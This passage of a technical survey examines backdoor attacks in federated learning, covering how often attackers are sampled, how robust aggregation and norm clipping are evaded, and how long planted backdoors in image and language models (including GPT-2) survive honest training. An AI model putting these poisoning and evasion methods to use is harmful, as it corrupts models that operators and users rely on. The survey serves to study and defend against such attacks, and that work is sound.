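The attacker therefore needs at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ clients to cut the loss to a tenth, which is five clients when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 47 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A real attack may need many more.

Rare sampling helps because a client that seldom takes part reveals less, so the same noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$. But $k$ counts all the clients the attacker controls, including those the server never samples. With 100 compromised phones, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would allow the loss to fall by a factor of $e^{50}$, so the bound would give no protection. A useful guarantee would need $\varepsilon$ to be around 0.01, and noise strong enough for that may ruin the model. The same study found that more privacy always strengthened this bound, but too much privacy made the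 model less confident and its individual predictions harder to certify.

### Robust aggregation when the sample is random

A rule such as Krum withstands only a limited number of malicious updates per round, and the server can sample more than that by chance even when few clients are malicious. With ten updates per round, Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious, the server samples four or more of them in about one round in 4,000. Over 500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 12%.

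Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients the server must sample to avoid such rounds. In the extreme case of one sampled client per round, training is safe only if that client is honest every time. With an attacker share of $a$, the probability of this over $T$ rounds is $(1-a)^T$, which soon approaches zero. For larger samples, they prove that with probability $p$ the attackers stay below half of every sample if the server samples at least

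$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4a(1-a)\big)$$

clients, or all of them if there are fewer. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, a 10% attacker share requires 26 clients per round and a 20% share requires 57. In an experiment on handwriting with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30, so the formula is cautious but of the right order.

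For the phone network with 100 compromised devices in ten million, the formula gives five clients. A server that samples 1,000 will practically never face a malicious majority, but it is still vulnerable to backdoors. The accompanying theorem guarantees that training approaches a point where the honest clients' average loss is nearly flat, with a remaining error that depends on the attackers' share and on how much honest updates differ. A model that fails only on a particular airline's planes can satisfy that condition, since those images hardly affect the average loss. The experiments used attacks designed to disrupt training in general and did not test backdoors.

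*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes a way to survive rounds in which attackers form a majority of the sampled clients. The server stores each client's latest momentum, a running average of its gradients. In each round it applies the robust rule to all the stored momentums, including those of clients it did not sample, so the attackers' share of the inputs always equals their share of all clients. With 25 clients, a 20% attacker share and 10% participation, training on CIFAR-10 remained stable in most settings, while robust versions of two standard methods collapsed in the first epoch.

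The guarantee is much narrower than the experiment. With Otsuka and colleagues' example constant and 10% participation, it covers an attacker share of at most about 0.2%. Because the server stores contributions, a malicious one stays in memory after the client leaves. It shrinks a little each round, and more slowly when the server samples clients less often. The attacker can therefore influence the model even in rounds it doesn't join, although the robust rule still limits that influence. A server with ten million clients would also need to store a vector as large as the model for each one.

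### Adversarial examples imply backdoors

Wang and colleagues prove that if the current model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, a backdoored model exists close to it. Their theorem concerns a fully connected network with ReLU activations (each neuron outputs zero for negative inputs) whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. Suppose that for each of $n$ backdoor inputs, some perturbation of size less than $\tau$ makes the network give the attacker's label. Then the attacker can change the weights of a single layer so that the unperturbed inputs get that label and a given set of ordinary inputs keep their old outputs.

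The construction copies the effect of the perturbation into the weights. Let $x$ be the signal that reaches the chosen layer from a backdoor input, and $x + e$ the signal from its perturbed version. The attacker looks for new weights $W'$ such that

$$W'x = W(x+e) \ \text{ for backdoor inputs}, \qquad W'x = Wx \ \text{ for ordinary inputs}$$

The later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the adversarial example, so they produce the attacker's label. These equations have a solution if the signals from all the inputs are linearly independent, and the smallest solution satisfies

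$$\|W' - W\| \le \frac{\tau\sqrt{n}}{s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals. It is small when some signals are nearly combinations of others, and the change may then have to be large. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which grows as backdoor inputs become harder to tell apart from ordinary ones inside the network. This is an argument for edge-case inputs, which look unlike the rest of the data.

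Linear independence is a strong assumption. A layer that receives 512 numbers can have at most 512 independent signals, so the signals from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can't all be independent. The theorem also covers only the ordinary inputs on the list, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a backdoored model exists, not how an attacker could reach it through training. Under norm clipping, an attacker who is rarely sampled still has to move the global model there in small steps, and honest training can undo those steps between the rounds in which the attacker takes part.

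Wang and colleagues add two results on detection. The first is that deciding whether a ReLU network differs anywhere from a reference function is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They show this by turning any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the problem has a solution. This worst-case result doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are hard to find, and a tester who suspects a certain kind of input can try some.

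The second result is that a backdoor can occupy a region so small that gradient-based methods almost never find it. The proof compares two functions that are both zero, with zero gradients, except where the average of the $n$ input values exceeds a threshold. The printed version sets the threshold at 1/2, but about half of all uniformly random inputs exceed that. A threshold of 3/4 fixes the proof, because a uniformly random input exceeds it with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about four in a million for 100 input values. Both results concern a finished model that already contains the backdoor, so they apply whether the attacker took part in every round or only a few.

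## Experiments that vary how often attackers take part

Researchers can use probability to calculate how often the server will sample an attacker, but they need experiments to measure how much each appearance strengthens a backdoor and how much honest training weakens it before the next appearance. Two early studies varied the attack frequency and reached opposite conclusions about attackers who are rarely sampled.

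### Rare attacks that failed and rare attacks that worked

Sun and colleagues compared an attacker who controlled 3.3% of the clients, an average of one compromised client per round, with one who controlled 0.33%, an average of one every ten rounds. The backdoor targeted the 7s of 30 writers, about 300 images. The team tested each share with attacks at a fixed frequency and with random sampling of clients, with and without a limit of 10 on the length of each update.

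The attack was weaker at the smaller share. Sun and colleagues concluded that the attack becomes less successful once attackers make up less than 1% of clients, and that an attacker needs to control many clients. The 1% figure is an estimate, because they tested no shares between 0.33% and 3.3%, and the drop could come anywhere in that range. It also applies only to a server that samples 30 clients per round, since sampling more would make attacks more frequent but each one weaker.

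Fixed-frequency attacks did slightly better than randomly sampled ones, probably because random sampling sometimes puts several attackers in the same round and leaves other rounds with none. By the sampling formula, a 3.3% share of attackers puts at least one in only 64% of rounds. In this study, attackers in the same round split one malicious update, so the extra ones add little. With a 0.33% share, attackers rarely land in the same round, and random sampling puts one in about 9% of rounds, close to the 10% of the fixed schedule.

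Wang and colleagues tested much lower rates of participation. In their fixed-frequency tests, an attacker took part as often as every round or as rarely as once every 100 rounds. In their random-sampling tests, attackers made up 0.5% to 5% of clients. The edge-case backdoor took longer to plant when attackers took part less often, but the attack still worked "as long as the FL process runs for long enough". The paper gives no general rule for how long that is.

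The two ranges differ in how hard they make the attack. In a system with 200 clients and ten sampled per round, as in the paper's CIFAR-10 task, a pool of 0.5% is a single client, which the server samples every 20 rounds on average. A pool of 5% puts at least one attacker in 41% of rounds. The paper also names no defence for the frequency tests, and its main tests against defences all used one attack every ten rounds. It therefore gives evidence that an attacker who appears once in 100 rounds can plant a backdoor, but not that the attack works at that frequency against clipping or Krum.

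### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference between the attack that worked and the one that faded is how much the honest clients' data contradicted the backdoor. Frequency alone can't explain the disagreement, since attackers took part up to ten times less often in the attack that worked.

In the handwriting study, each person's images included roughly ten 7s, so a round of 30 clients trained on about 300 of them, nearly all labelled correctly. The target writers could also take part as honest clients. If all 30 target writers did, the server would sample two or three of them, on average, in the ten rounds between attacks. Each would train the model on correctly labelled images of the kind the attacker wanted it to misread. In the main edge-case tests, by contrast, no honest client had a picture of a Southwest plane.

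Under the forgetting model, the handwriting backdoor loses much of its strength between attacks, so its peak stays low however long training continues. The edge-case backdoor loses so little that the effects of successive attacks add up. Longer training therefore mainly helps the edge-case attacker, who can make up for appearing a tenth as often by waiting ten times as long.

Wang and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled edge-case examples, and the results support part of this explanation. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest clients' share of the edge-case examples rose from zero to 50% and then to 90%, though it remained fairly strong at 50%.

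In the word-prediction task, the researchers distributed sentences with a favourable ending among 80,000 clients, using 40,000 sentences to give honest clients half of the examples and 72,000 to give them 90%. The server sampled ten clients per round, and an attacker took part every ten rounds. Between attacks, honest clients trained on about 50 of these contradicting sentences in the first case and 90 in the second, while the attacker's data contained the backdoor sentence 100 times.

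This test made the edge-case setting more like the one in the handwriting study, and the results changed in the expected direction. But Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the test at different attack frequencies, so it doesn't show how common an input must be for an attack to fail when attackers rarely take part.

A defence can also interfere with honest clients' correction of the backdoor. In another of their tests, Krum never accepted an update from any of the ten honest clients who held correctly labelled Southwest planes. It rejected the data-poisoning attacker too, but if an attacker got past Krum by using PGD, little honest data would counteract the backdoor.

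### One appearance or constant presence

Lycklama and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by varying the target within the same experiment. On handwritten digits, they compared a backdoor for ordinary 7s with one for European-style 7s. On CIFAR-10, they compared green cars with Southwest planes. The server sampled 30 of 3,383 clients for the digits and 40 of 100 for CIFAR-10. In the basic tests, one sampled client was malicious, either in a single round or in every round.

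Without a norm bound, one client could plant a backdoor for either common inputs or rare digits in one round by scaling up its update. Honest training almost eliminated the backdoor for common inputs within a few rounds, but the one for rare digits lasted at least 200 rounds.

A norm bound stopped the single-shot attack on both kinds of target. For common inputs, three attacks designed to work within a bound (PGD, Neurotoxin and Anticipate) also failed when the attacker had only one round. Anticipate simulates several rounds of future training and looks for an update whose effect will survive them.

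An attacker who took part in every round did better. The server set the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, which left most honest updates unchanged. These were the results:

| Target | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | Below 10% success throughout | Below 10% success throughout |
| Rare inputs | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

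When the schedule, the network and the defence were held fixed, whether the attack worked depended on how rare the target was. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation above.

The researchers then added a pixel pattern to the common inputs, which raised attack success by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients have correctly labeled 7s but none with the pattern, so the pattern turns a common input into a rare one. Most newer papers test pixel patterns, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors for inputs that many honest clients hold.

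More attackers per round could overcome the bound even for common inputs. On the digits, success stayed near zero with up to two malicious clients among the 30 sampled, but exceeded 50% with eight. On CIFAR-10, success was low with two malicious clients among 40 and exceeded 50% with 20. To average the higher number in each case, an attacker would need to control about 27% of all clients for the digits and half for CIFAR-10.

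Lycklama and colleagues conclude that norm bounds give useful protection in practice, since a server is likely to sample an attacker once but unlikely to keep doing so. They estimate that attackers would need to control more than 1% of clients to attack continuously, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system. Their setting implies a higher figure, since one attacker in every 30 sampled clients is 3.3% of the population, or about 330,000 phones out of ten million.

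But these experiments cover only attackers who take part once or in every round, not those whom the server samples occasionally. On the digits, 75 malicious updates were enough for a rare target. If honest training did not weaken the backdoor between attacks, an attacker who took part every ten rounds would need about 740 rounds, and one who took part every 100 rounds would need about 7,400. For the 500 updates on CIFAR-10, the figures are about 5,000 and 50,000 rounds. The real numbers would probably be higher, because longer gaps give honest training more time to weaken the backdoor.

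In the edge-case study, an attacker who took part every ten rounds got past clipping on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the dataset can be easier to attack than it was here. One likely reason is that the attacker was one of ten sampled clients, compared with one of 40 here, so with equal weights each malicious update counted four times as much. The networks, clipping bounds and starting points also differed. Attack frequency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of clients in each round.

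### Newer attacks at intervals of up to ten rounds

Yang and colleagues tested layer-wise alignment, the attack that limits the length of each layer's change separately, with one attacker taking part every one to five rounds. They compared it with ordinary trigger training and the critical-layers attack over 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with Multi-Krum or FLAME as the defence.

Every attack became weaker as the interval between the attacker's rounds grew. Ordinary trigger training failed at all intervals because the defences rejected nearly all of its updates. The critical-layers attack lost almost all its effect at longer intervals, particularly on CIFAR-100, so its high success rates in earlier tests depended on constant participation. Layer-wise alignment performed about as well at an interval of five rounds as it did with an attacker in every round. Even at the longest interval,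 the attacker took part 60 times, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who take part only a few times.

Yang and colleagues also sampled clients at random, with 2%, 4%, 6% or 10% of the 100 clients compromised. With ten clients sampled per round, at least one attacker takes part in 19%, 35%, 48% and 67% of rounds, respectively. At 2%, attackers therefore take part about as often as in the five-round schedule, and layer-wise alignment remained effective in both tests. When more than 4% of clients were compromised, they report high attack success against all the defences they tested.

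Ordinary trigger training failed against Multi-Krum when a fixed schedule supplied one attacker at a time, but it did better when clients were sampled at random and 10% of them were malicious. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rounds in which several malicious clients appear together. Similar malicious updates in the same round can raise each other's chances of passing Multi-Krum. Two or more malicious clients appear in 26% of rounds when 10% of clients are malicious, but in only 1% of rounds when 2% are.

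A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested an attack called EDBA. It fits the trigger to the model but does not aim for a particular label at that stage. It looks for a pattern $T$ that changes the model's output as much as possible:

$$\max_T \sum_x d\big(f_w(x+T),\, f_w(x)\big)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the model's output for a clean image, $f_w(x+T)$ is its output for the same image with the trigger, and $d$ measures how much the two differ in direction. The malicious client then trains the model to give the attacker's label for triggered images. The aim is to separate the backdoor from the main task so that updates from honest clients interfere with it less.

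In the fixed-frequency test, one of 200 clients attacked every ten rounds during the first 200 rounds, for a total of 20 malicious updates. On unevenly distributed data, attack success reached 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. In a test on Yelp reviews with the same interval, attack success reached nearly 100% after only a few malicious updates.

Attackers took part much more often in the random-sampling tests. They made up 5% of the 200 clients on CIFAR-10 and 10%, 15% or 25% on Tiny-ImageNet. With ten clients sampled per round, at least one attacker took part in about 41%, 66%, 81% and 95% of rounds, respectively. The backdoor took hold faster when there were more attackers, and its success rate quickly approached 100% when they made up 15% or more of clients. The paper argues from these results that even a small fraction of compromised clients is dangerous, but in a network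 of ten million phones, 10% would be a million phones.

The one-in-ten result is more relevant to rare participation, but it has two weaknesses. The paper reports no test of the optimised trigger on a model that never received a malicious update, so some of the success may come from the trigger alone. The comparison with other attacks also looks doubtful, because ordinary trigger training reached only 9% success without a defence, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 98% for it with the same type of network on the same dataset.

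*SADBA*, a 2025 conference paper by Feng, Lai and colleagues, starts from the problem that the server seldom samples some malicious clients, whose local models then contribute little to the backdoor. In the attack, malicious clients compare their errors on the backdoor task, and those that have fallen behind are meant to train for longer and in larger steps. However, the rule as printed speeds up clients whose error is below average, which are the ones ahead.

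The SADBA experiments do not vary how often attackers take part. Each malicious client takes part in one round, sending a scaled-up update, and the researchers then track the backdoor for 50 to 80 rounds. In a CIFAR-10 test with 400 clients, the strongest version of SADBA still had 80% success after 50 rounds, compared with 5% for ordinary model replacement. But the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, during the attack and had recovered to only 20% after 50 rounds. An operator would notice accuracy that low immediately. The high success rate may also be misleading, because a damaged model that labels most images "bird" would pass the backdoor test even if it ignored the trigger.

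Feng and colleagues also give minimum attacker shares for SADBA of 1% in a system with 100 clients and 0.1% in one with 1,000, which is one client in each case. This is the smallest number of attackers with which the method can run, not a number at which the researchers found it to succeed. By the same calculation, one rival method needs 510 attackers, or 510% of the clients in a 100-client system.

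### How rare the tested attacks are

The table shows the lowest attack frequency in each study that varied it. For random sampling, the number of clients and the size of the pool determine the frequencies.

| Study | Schedule | Rarest setting | Rounds with an attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Fixed | One every 10 rounds | 10% | Weaker than with one per round |
| Sun and colleagues | Random | 0.33% of clients | 9% | Slightly weaker than the fixed schedule |
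| Wang and colleagues, edge cases | Fixed | One every 100 rounds | 1% | Slow but successful |
| Wang and colleagues, edge cases | Random | 0.5% of clients | 5% with the CIFAR-10 set-up | Slow but successful |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed | One every 5 rounds | 20% | Layer-wise alignment still effective |
| Yang and colleagues | Random | 2% of clients | 19% | Layer-wise alignment still effective |
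| Wang and colleagues, EDBA | Random | 5% of clients | 41% | High success |

Only the edge-case study tests attacks that are clearly less frequent than one round in ten. Many other papers test a single frequency that is at least that high. In the single-client tests of A3FL and DOPA, an attacker takes part in one round out of ten. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10% of clients for 300 rounds, and the settings that Lachnit and Karame tabulate include an attacker pool of 5% to 30% of clients.

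Two results from earlier sections also come from attacks in about one round in 100, although neither study aimed to compare frequencies. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, eight malicious clients reached 50% success by scaling up their updates. Chironex fell below 50% with a single malicious client. The three results at this frequency involve different tasks, triggers and kinds of update, so they don't establish a common threshold.

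Real attackers could take part even less often. An attacker with one phone in a network of ten million can do little more than a single-shot attack, and Lycklama and colleagues stopped that kind of attack with a norm bound in their experiments.

### What each schedule can show

A fixed-frequency schedule isolates the effect of the attack interval better than random sampling does. Every run at a given frequency has the same number of malicious updates at the same times, so luck in sampling the attacker can't explain a difference between two frequencies. Sun and colleagues preferred this schedule for their later experiments partly because it makes each attack's effect easy to see. But because it includes only one attacker at a time, at regular intervals, it can't show what happens when several attackers are selected in the same round or when the server goes unusually long without selecting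 one.

Researchers who vary how often attackers take part have to decide when to measure the backdoor's success. A backdoor can fade between attacks, so if they report only a final success rate, they also need to report the number of rounds since the last attack.

Random sampling comes closer to a real system, but the number of attacks varies from run to run. If each round has probability $p$ of including an attacker, the number of rounds $A$ with an attacker in a run of $T$ rounds has mean and standard deviation

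$$E[A] = pT, \qquad \text{SD}(A) = \sqrt{pT(1-p)}$$

In the 300-round test with a 2% pool, the mean number of attacks per run is 57 and the standard deviation is about 7, so most runs contain a similar number. If the server samples a malicious client in one round out of ten on average over 50 rounds, as in the DOPA tests, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.1. About 11% of such runs would contain two attacks or fewer, and 12% would contain eight or more. If the server samples the attacker once every 100 rounds on average, 13% of 200-round runs would contain no attacks.

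A single run at a low attack frequency is therefore weak evidence, whether the attack succeeds or fails. An average over several runs can also mislead. If the backdoor reaches 90% in half of the runs and 0% in the other half, the 45% average matches neither outcome and doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

Results also vary for reasons unrelated to how often attackers happen to be selected. Yang and colleagues averaged their main results over five runs with an attacker in every round. The standard deviation was usually below three percentage points but reached 8.4 for one combination of network and defence. Random sampling of attackers would add to this variation.

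The timing of measurements also matters under random sampling. Yang and colleagues report average success over the last ten rounds, which works well when attacks are frequent. If an attacker appeared in only 1% of rounds, there would be a 90% chance that none took part in those ten, and the result would depend mostly on how long ago the last attack happened and how quickly the backdoor fades.

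## Experiments that remove the attackers and watch the backdoor fade

To find out how quickly a backdoor fades, researchers let attackers take part for a while, remove them, and continue training with honest clients only. These tests are also relevant to attackers who take part rarely, because the backdoor can fade between their appearances. An attacker who takes part in 1% of rounds waits through 99 honest rounds on average. If the backdoor disappears within 20 rounds, the attacker has to rebuild it almost from nothing each time. However, of the 19 studies in *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that divide a trigger among several clients, 12 report no period of honest-only training.

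### Why honest training erodes a backdoor

Honest clients unknowingly weaken the backdoor when their training changes weights that it uses. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) identified which of the clients' images cause this. They let an attacker replace the global model in a single round with one that labelled cars in front of a striped wall as birds. They then removed certain kinds of image from the honest clients' data and continued training.

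Without other pictures of cars, the backdoor lasted much longer. Ordinary cars look like the attacker's cars, so a network that learns to label one "car" tends to label the other the same way. Without pictures of birds, the backdoor faded sooner, because honest training on birds normally reinforces the attacker's label. Removing any other class made little difference. These results fit the durability of edge-case backdoors.

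Neural networks also lose the ability to do tasks they are no longer trained on, even when the new training data doesn't contradict the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How the attacker trains the model affects how quickly the backdoor fades. When Dai and Li put more poisoned images into each training batch, the backdoor became weaker and shorter-lived. They attribute this to overfitting, since the model was trained on too few ordinary cars to learn what distinguished the cars with striped walls behind them.

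### Neurotoxin and the length of the attack

Neurotoxin uses a mask to avoid changing the weights that honest clients change most. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the same attack without the mask on ten tasks, covering word prediction, sentiment, photographs and handwriting. Each task had between 1,000 and 8,000 clients, and one attacker took part in every round of the attack. The shortest attack lasted 40 rounds, the fewest the unmasked version needed to reach 100% success with every trigger.

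The table gives lifespans in rounds, at a 50% threshold, for three sets of trigger phrases in the Reddit word-prediction task. The first number is for the unmasked attack and the second for Neurotoxin.

| Subject of the phrases | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 11 → 67 | 18 → 110 | 44 → 197 | 55 → 235 |
| Skin colour | 17 → 70 | 25 → 105 | 78 → 123 | 108 → 173 |
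| Roads | 18 → 54 | 63 → 147 | 124 → 235 | 159 → 173 |

Zhang and colleagues say that Neurotoxin roughly doubles durability, which is a fair summary, though the gains in the table range from less than a tenth to sixfold. On photographs, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100. Neurotoxin made little difference on film reviews or with GPT-2, a larger language model, where the unmasked backdoor already lasted well. On handwritten digits with an edge-case backdoor, Neurotoxin's success stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds, so the backdoor's lifespan was too long to measure.

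After 80 rounds of attack, masking 1% to 5% of the weights lengthened the backdoor's lifespan for all three sets of phrases, while masking 45% cut it to 16 rounds or fewer.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how easily a change in the weights disturbs the finished backdoor. If every weight receives a small random change with variance $\sigma^2$, the backdoor's loss rises on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

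where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. On CIFAR-10, this sum was 2,331 for the unmasked attack and 668 for Neurotoxin, so the same random disturbance would do less than a third of the damage. Honest updates aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to durability.

The unmasked attack had reached 100% success after 40 rounds, but continuing it to 100 rounds made the backdoor last five to nine times as long. The success rate at the end of an attack therefore doesn't show how long the backdoor will last.

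### Chameleon and FCBA

Dai and Li's attack, Chameleon, uses their findings about cars and birds. The malicious client first trains the layers that turn an image into a list of features, pulling the features of poisoned images towards those of the target class and away from those of the original class. It then freezes these layers and trains the final classifier as usual.

In the tests, the server clipped updates and sampled ten of 100 clients per round, including one malicious client in every round of the attack. After 230 rounds of attack on CIFAR-10, the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three rival attacks. A backdoor for cars with racing stripes, which vary more in position and colour, lasted 264 rounds, compared with 70. After 150 rounds of attack on CIFAR-100, the backdoor lasted 661 rounds, compared with 229. Other defences cut the 661 rounds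 to 150 (added noise), 102 (FLAME) and 72 (Krum).

In the CIFAR-100 test, the rival attack Neurotoxin lasted only 112 rounds, compared with 133 for ordinary PGD training. When Dai and Li made the clients' data moderately more uneven, Neurotoxin's lifespan rose to 230 rounds and Chameleon's fell to 261, so a ranking of attacks by durability can depend heavily on how researchers divide the data.

The full-combination attack, FCBA, builds on the attack that gives each malicious client one piece of a pixel pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, a 2024 conference paper, divide the pattern into four blocks and use every combination of one, two or three. This makes

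$$\binom{4}{1} + \binom{4}{2} + \binom{4}{3} = 4 + 6 + 4 = 14$$

partial triggers, one for each of 14 malicious clients. Each client sends a single scaled-up update. The researchers then measured success after 120 honest rounds:

| Dataset | FCBA | One piece per client |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 57.8% | 0.95% |

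The comparison favours FCBA because it uses 14 malicious clients instead of four, although Liu and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels similar. *SoK* also raises this objection. On traffic signs, FCBA's success was 56.6% after 80 rounds and 57.8% after 120, so it had stopped falling. The forgetting model, in which a backdoor loses the same share of its strength in every honest round, doesn't predict this plateau.

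FCBA's attackers didn't need to take part in every round. Lachnit and Karame list its schedule as one attacker every second round over 27 rounds, which matches 14 appearances. But the attack depends on scaled-up updates, and tighter clipping reduced its remaining success after 120 rounds.

### EDBA and STAIN-FL

EDBA, which fits its trigger to the model, lasted longer than Neurotoxin in a test by Wang and colleagues. They trained on CIFAR-10 with FLAME as the defence and removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds. EDBA's success stayed high for over 1,000 more rounds, while the success of Neurotoxin and a fixed patch gradually declined. Wang and colleagues don't state how often attackers took part. Some of EDBA's durability, like some of its success, may come from the trigger alone.

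In a test on Yelp reviews, the attacker took part only about ten times, once every ten rounds, and the backdoor persisted after the attacker left. The trigger consisted of rare words, so honest clients' reviews seldom paired it with the correct label.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse and continuous attacks directly. Four organisations train a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One of them labels these events as normal when the scene is dark, so low light acts as a natural trigger. Like Neurotoxin, the attack changes only the weights that have moved least. The attacker sent malicious updates in all or only some of about 30 rounds, and honest training then continued for more than 900 rounds. The server used either federated averaging or FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the global model.

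The table gives averages over five mask sizes. The counts of rounds above a threshold include rounds that were not consecutive.

| Attack and training method | Accuracy lost during attack | Peak success | Later rounds above 50% | Later rounds above 25% | Rounds until success settled below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, FedAvg | 1.7 points | 56.7% | 3 | 336 | 120 |
| Continuous, FedAvg | 7.5 points | 77.1% | 8 | 301 | 82 |
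| Sparse, FedProx | 1.0 point | 54.2% | 2 | 308 | 119 |
| Continuous, FedProx | 4.2 points | 72.6% | 6 | 316 | 136 |

The backdoor's success rate could "settle" below 25% after 120 rounds and still exceed 25% in 336 rounds, apparently because Kaur and colleagues judged settling over a window of rounds, and the rate still fluctuated from round to round.

They conclude that sparse attacks are weaker but more durable, but the evidence for durability is thin. Sparse attacks settled later on average under FedAvg but sooner under FedProx. The difference under FedAvg comes from the setting that changes the fewest weights, where the sparse attack took 250 rounds to settle and the continuous attack took 53. Without that setting, the averages are 88 and 89 rounds. In that setting, neither attack's success settled below 20% within 919 rounds after the attack.

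An unattacked detector also misses some crimes in the dark, and Kaur and colleagues count every such miss as a success for the attacker. Ordinary error may therefore account for part of a success rate that stays between 20% and 25% for hundreds of rounds. The setting also differs greatly from a phone network, since all four organisations take part in every round and the malicious one holds 38% of the training videos.

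### What changes a reported lifespan

The choice of threshold can determine how long a backdoor appears to last. With a 50% threshold, the STAIN-FL backdoors counted as gone almost as soon as the attack ended, but with a 25% threshold they lasted for hundreds of rounds. In one CIFAR-10 test by Dao and colleagues, an edge-case backdoor averaged 46.6% success at the end of the attack but had a lifespan of zero, the same as a backdoor that vanishes at once. On tasks with two labels, guessing already gives about 50% success, so Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%, although some of their tables use 60%.

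The definition of lifespan also matters, because Zhang and colleagues use two. In their text, lifespan runs to the first round in which success is below the threshold, while in their formula it runs to the last round above it. Success can fluctuate a good deal between those rounds. Under the robust learning rate defence, the pixel backdoor averaged only 11.3% success late in Dao and colleagues' attack but had a lifespan of 97 rounds, so its success must have risen again around the time the attackers left.

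The honest clients' learning rate controls how quickly they overwrite the backdoor. In the original A3FL experiments, this rate drops sharply to 0.002 when the attack begins. Lachnit and Karame repeated the attack with a constant rate of 0.02, and the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. For Chameleon, they list an honest-client rate of 0.005 after the attack, down from a peak of about 0.2 earlier in training. A backdoor might not last for 1,106 rounds if honest clients used a higher learning rate.

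Dao and colleagues found that a larger server step size also made a fixed-pattern backdoor fade faster after the attack, but it made the backdoor take hold faster during the attack too. If an attacker is rarely sampled, a larger step therefore strengthens the backdoor more each time the attacker takes part and weakens it more before the next time.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when the attack stops. An attacker who stops later has more rounds to strengthen the backdoor, and if learning rates fall over time, the honest clients then have to remove it in smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues compared two language models and concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from larger ones. But they began attacking the smaller model at round 2,000 and GPT-2 at round 0, so size was not the only difference.

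Some reported lifespans are only minimums because the experiment ended before the backdoor faded. Dao and colleagues, for example, followed backdoors for 300 rounds and report several lifespans of 299.

### From a long lifespan to rare appearances

Neurotoxin and Chameleon began with at least 40 consecutive rounds of attack. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) explicitly states the usual assumption that the attacker controls enough clients for the server always to choose them during the attack rounds. A long lifespan after such a run shows that the finished backdoor could survive a long gap between attacks, but not that attacks in nonconsecutive rounds could have planted it.

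In the forgetting model, a backdoor's lifespan determines $r$, the share of the backdoor that survives each honest round, but not $g$, the gain from each attacker appearance. Suppose $g$ is 0.05 and the backdoor loses half its strength in 67 rounds, the lifespan of one Neurotoxin backdoor after 40 rounds of attack. Forty consecutive appearances would bring it to 87% of full strength, but one appearance every 100 rounds would never bring it above 8%. To reach half strength on that schedule, the backdoor would need a half-life of about 1,270 rounds, or about 120 rounds if $g$ were 0.3.

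Real backdoors may perform worse than this calculation predicts, because it uses the same $r$ after every attack. In the Reddit results, backdoors fade faster after shorter attacks, so a backdoor planted in a single appearance may fade even faster.

A few experiments space out the attacker's appearances. Zhang and colleagues had the attacker take part in every second round on the Reddit task. The backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 for the unmasked attack and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin. Both schedules apparently involved 40 malicious updates, so the drop reflects the honest rounds in between. In *SPA* (2025), the server selected three malicious clients at random during a 100-round window. With no defence, the attack's success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds.

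The closest test to the one needed comes from Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, who designed the Anticipate attack for attackers who are sampled only occasionally. The attacker uses its own data to simulate the next $k$ rounds of honest training and chooses the submitted model $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_i) + L_{\text{main}}(\theta_i)\big]$$

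where $\theta_i$ is the simulated global model $i$ rounds later, and the two losses measure its errors on the backdoor and on ordinary data. Wen and colleagues placed 100 attacks at random within the first 500 rounds and none afterwards, with a limit on the length of updates. At the end of training, Anticipate's success rate was 60%, compared with 20% for an attack that ignored future rounds. Scattered appearances can therefore plant a lasting backdoor, at least when there are 100 of them and they occur in one round out of five.

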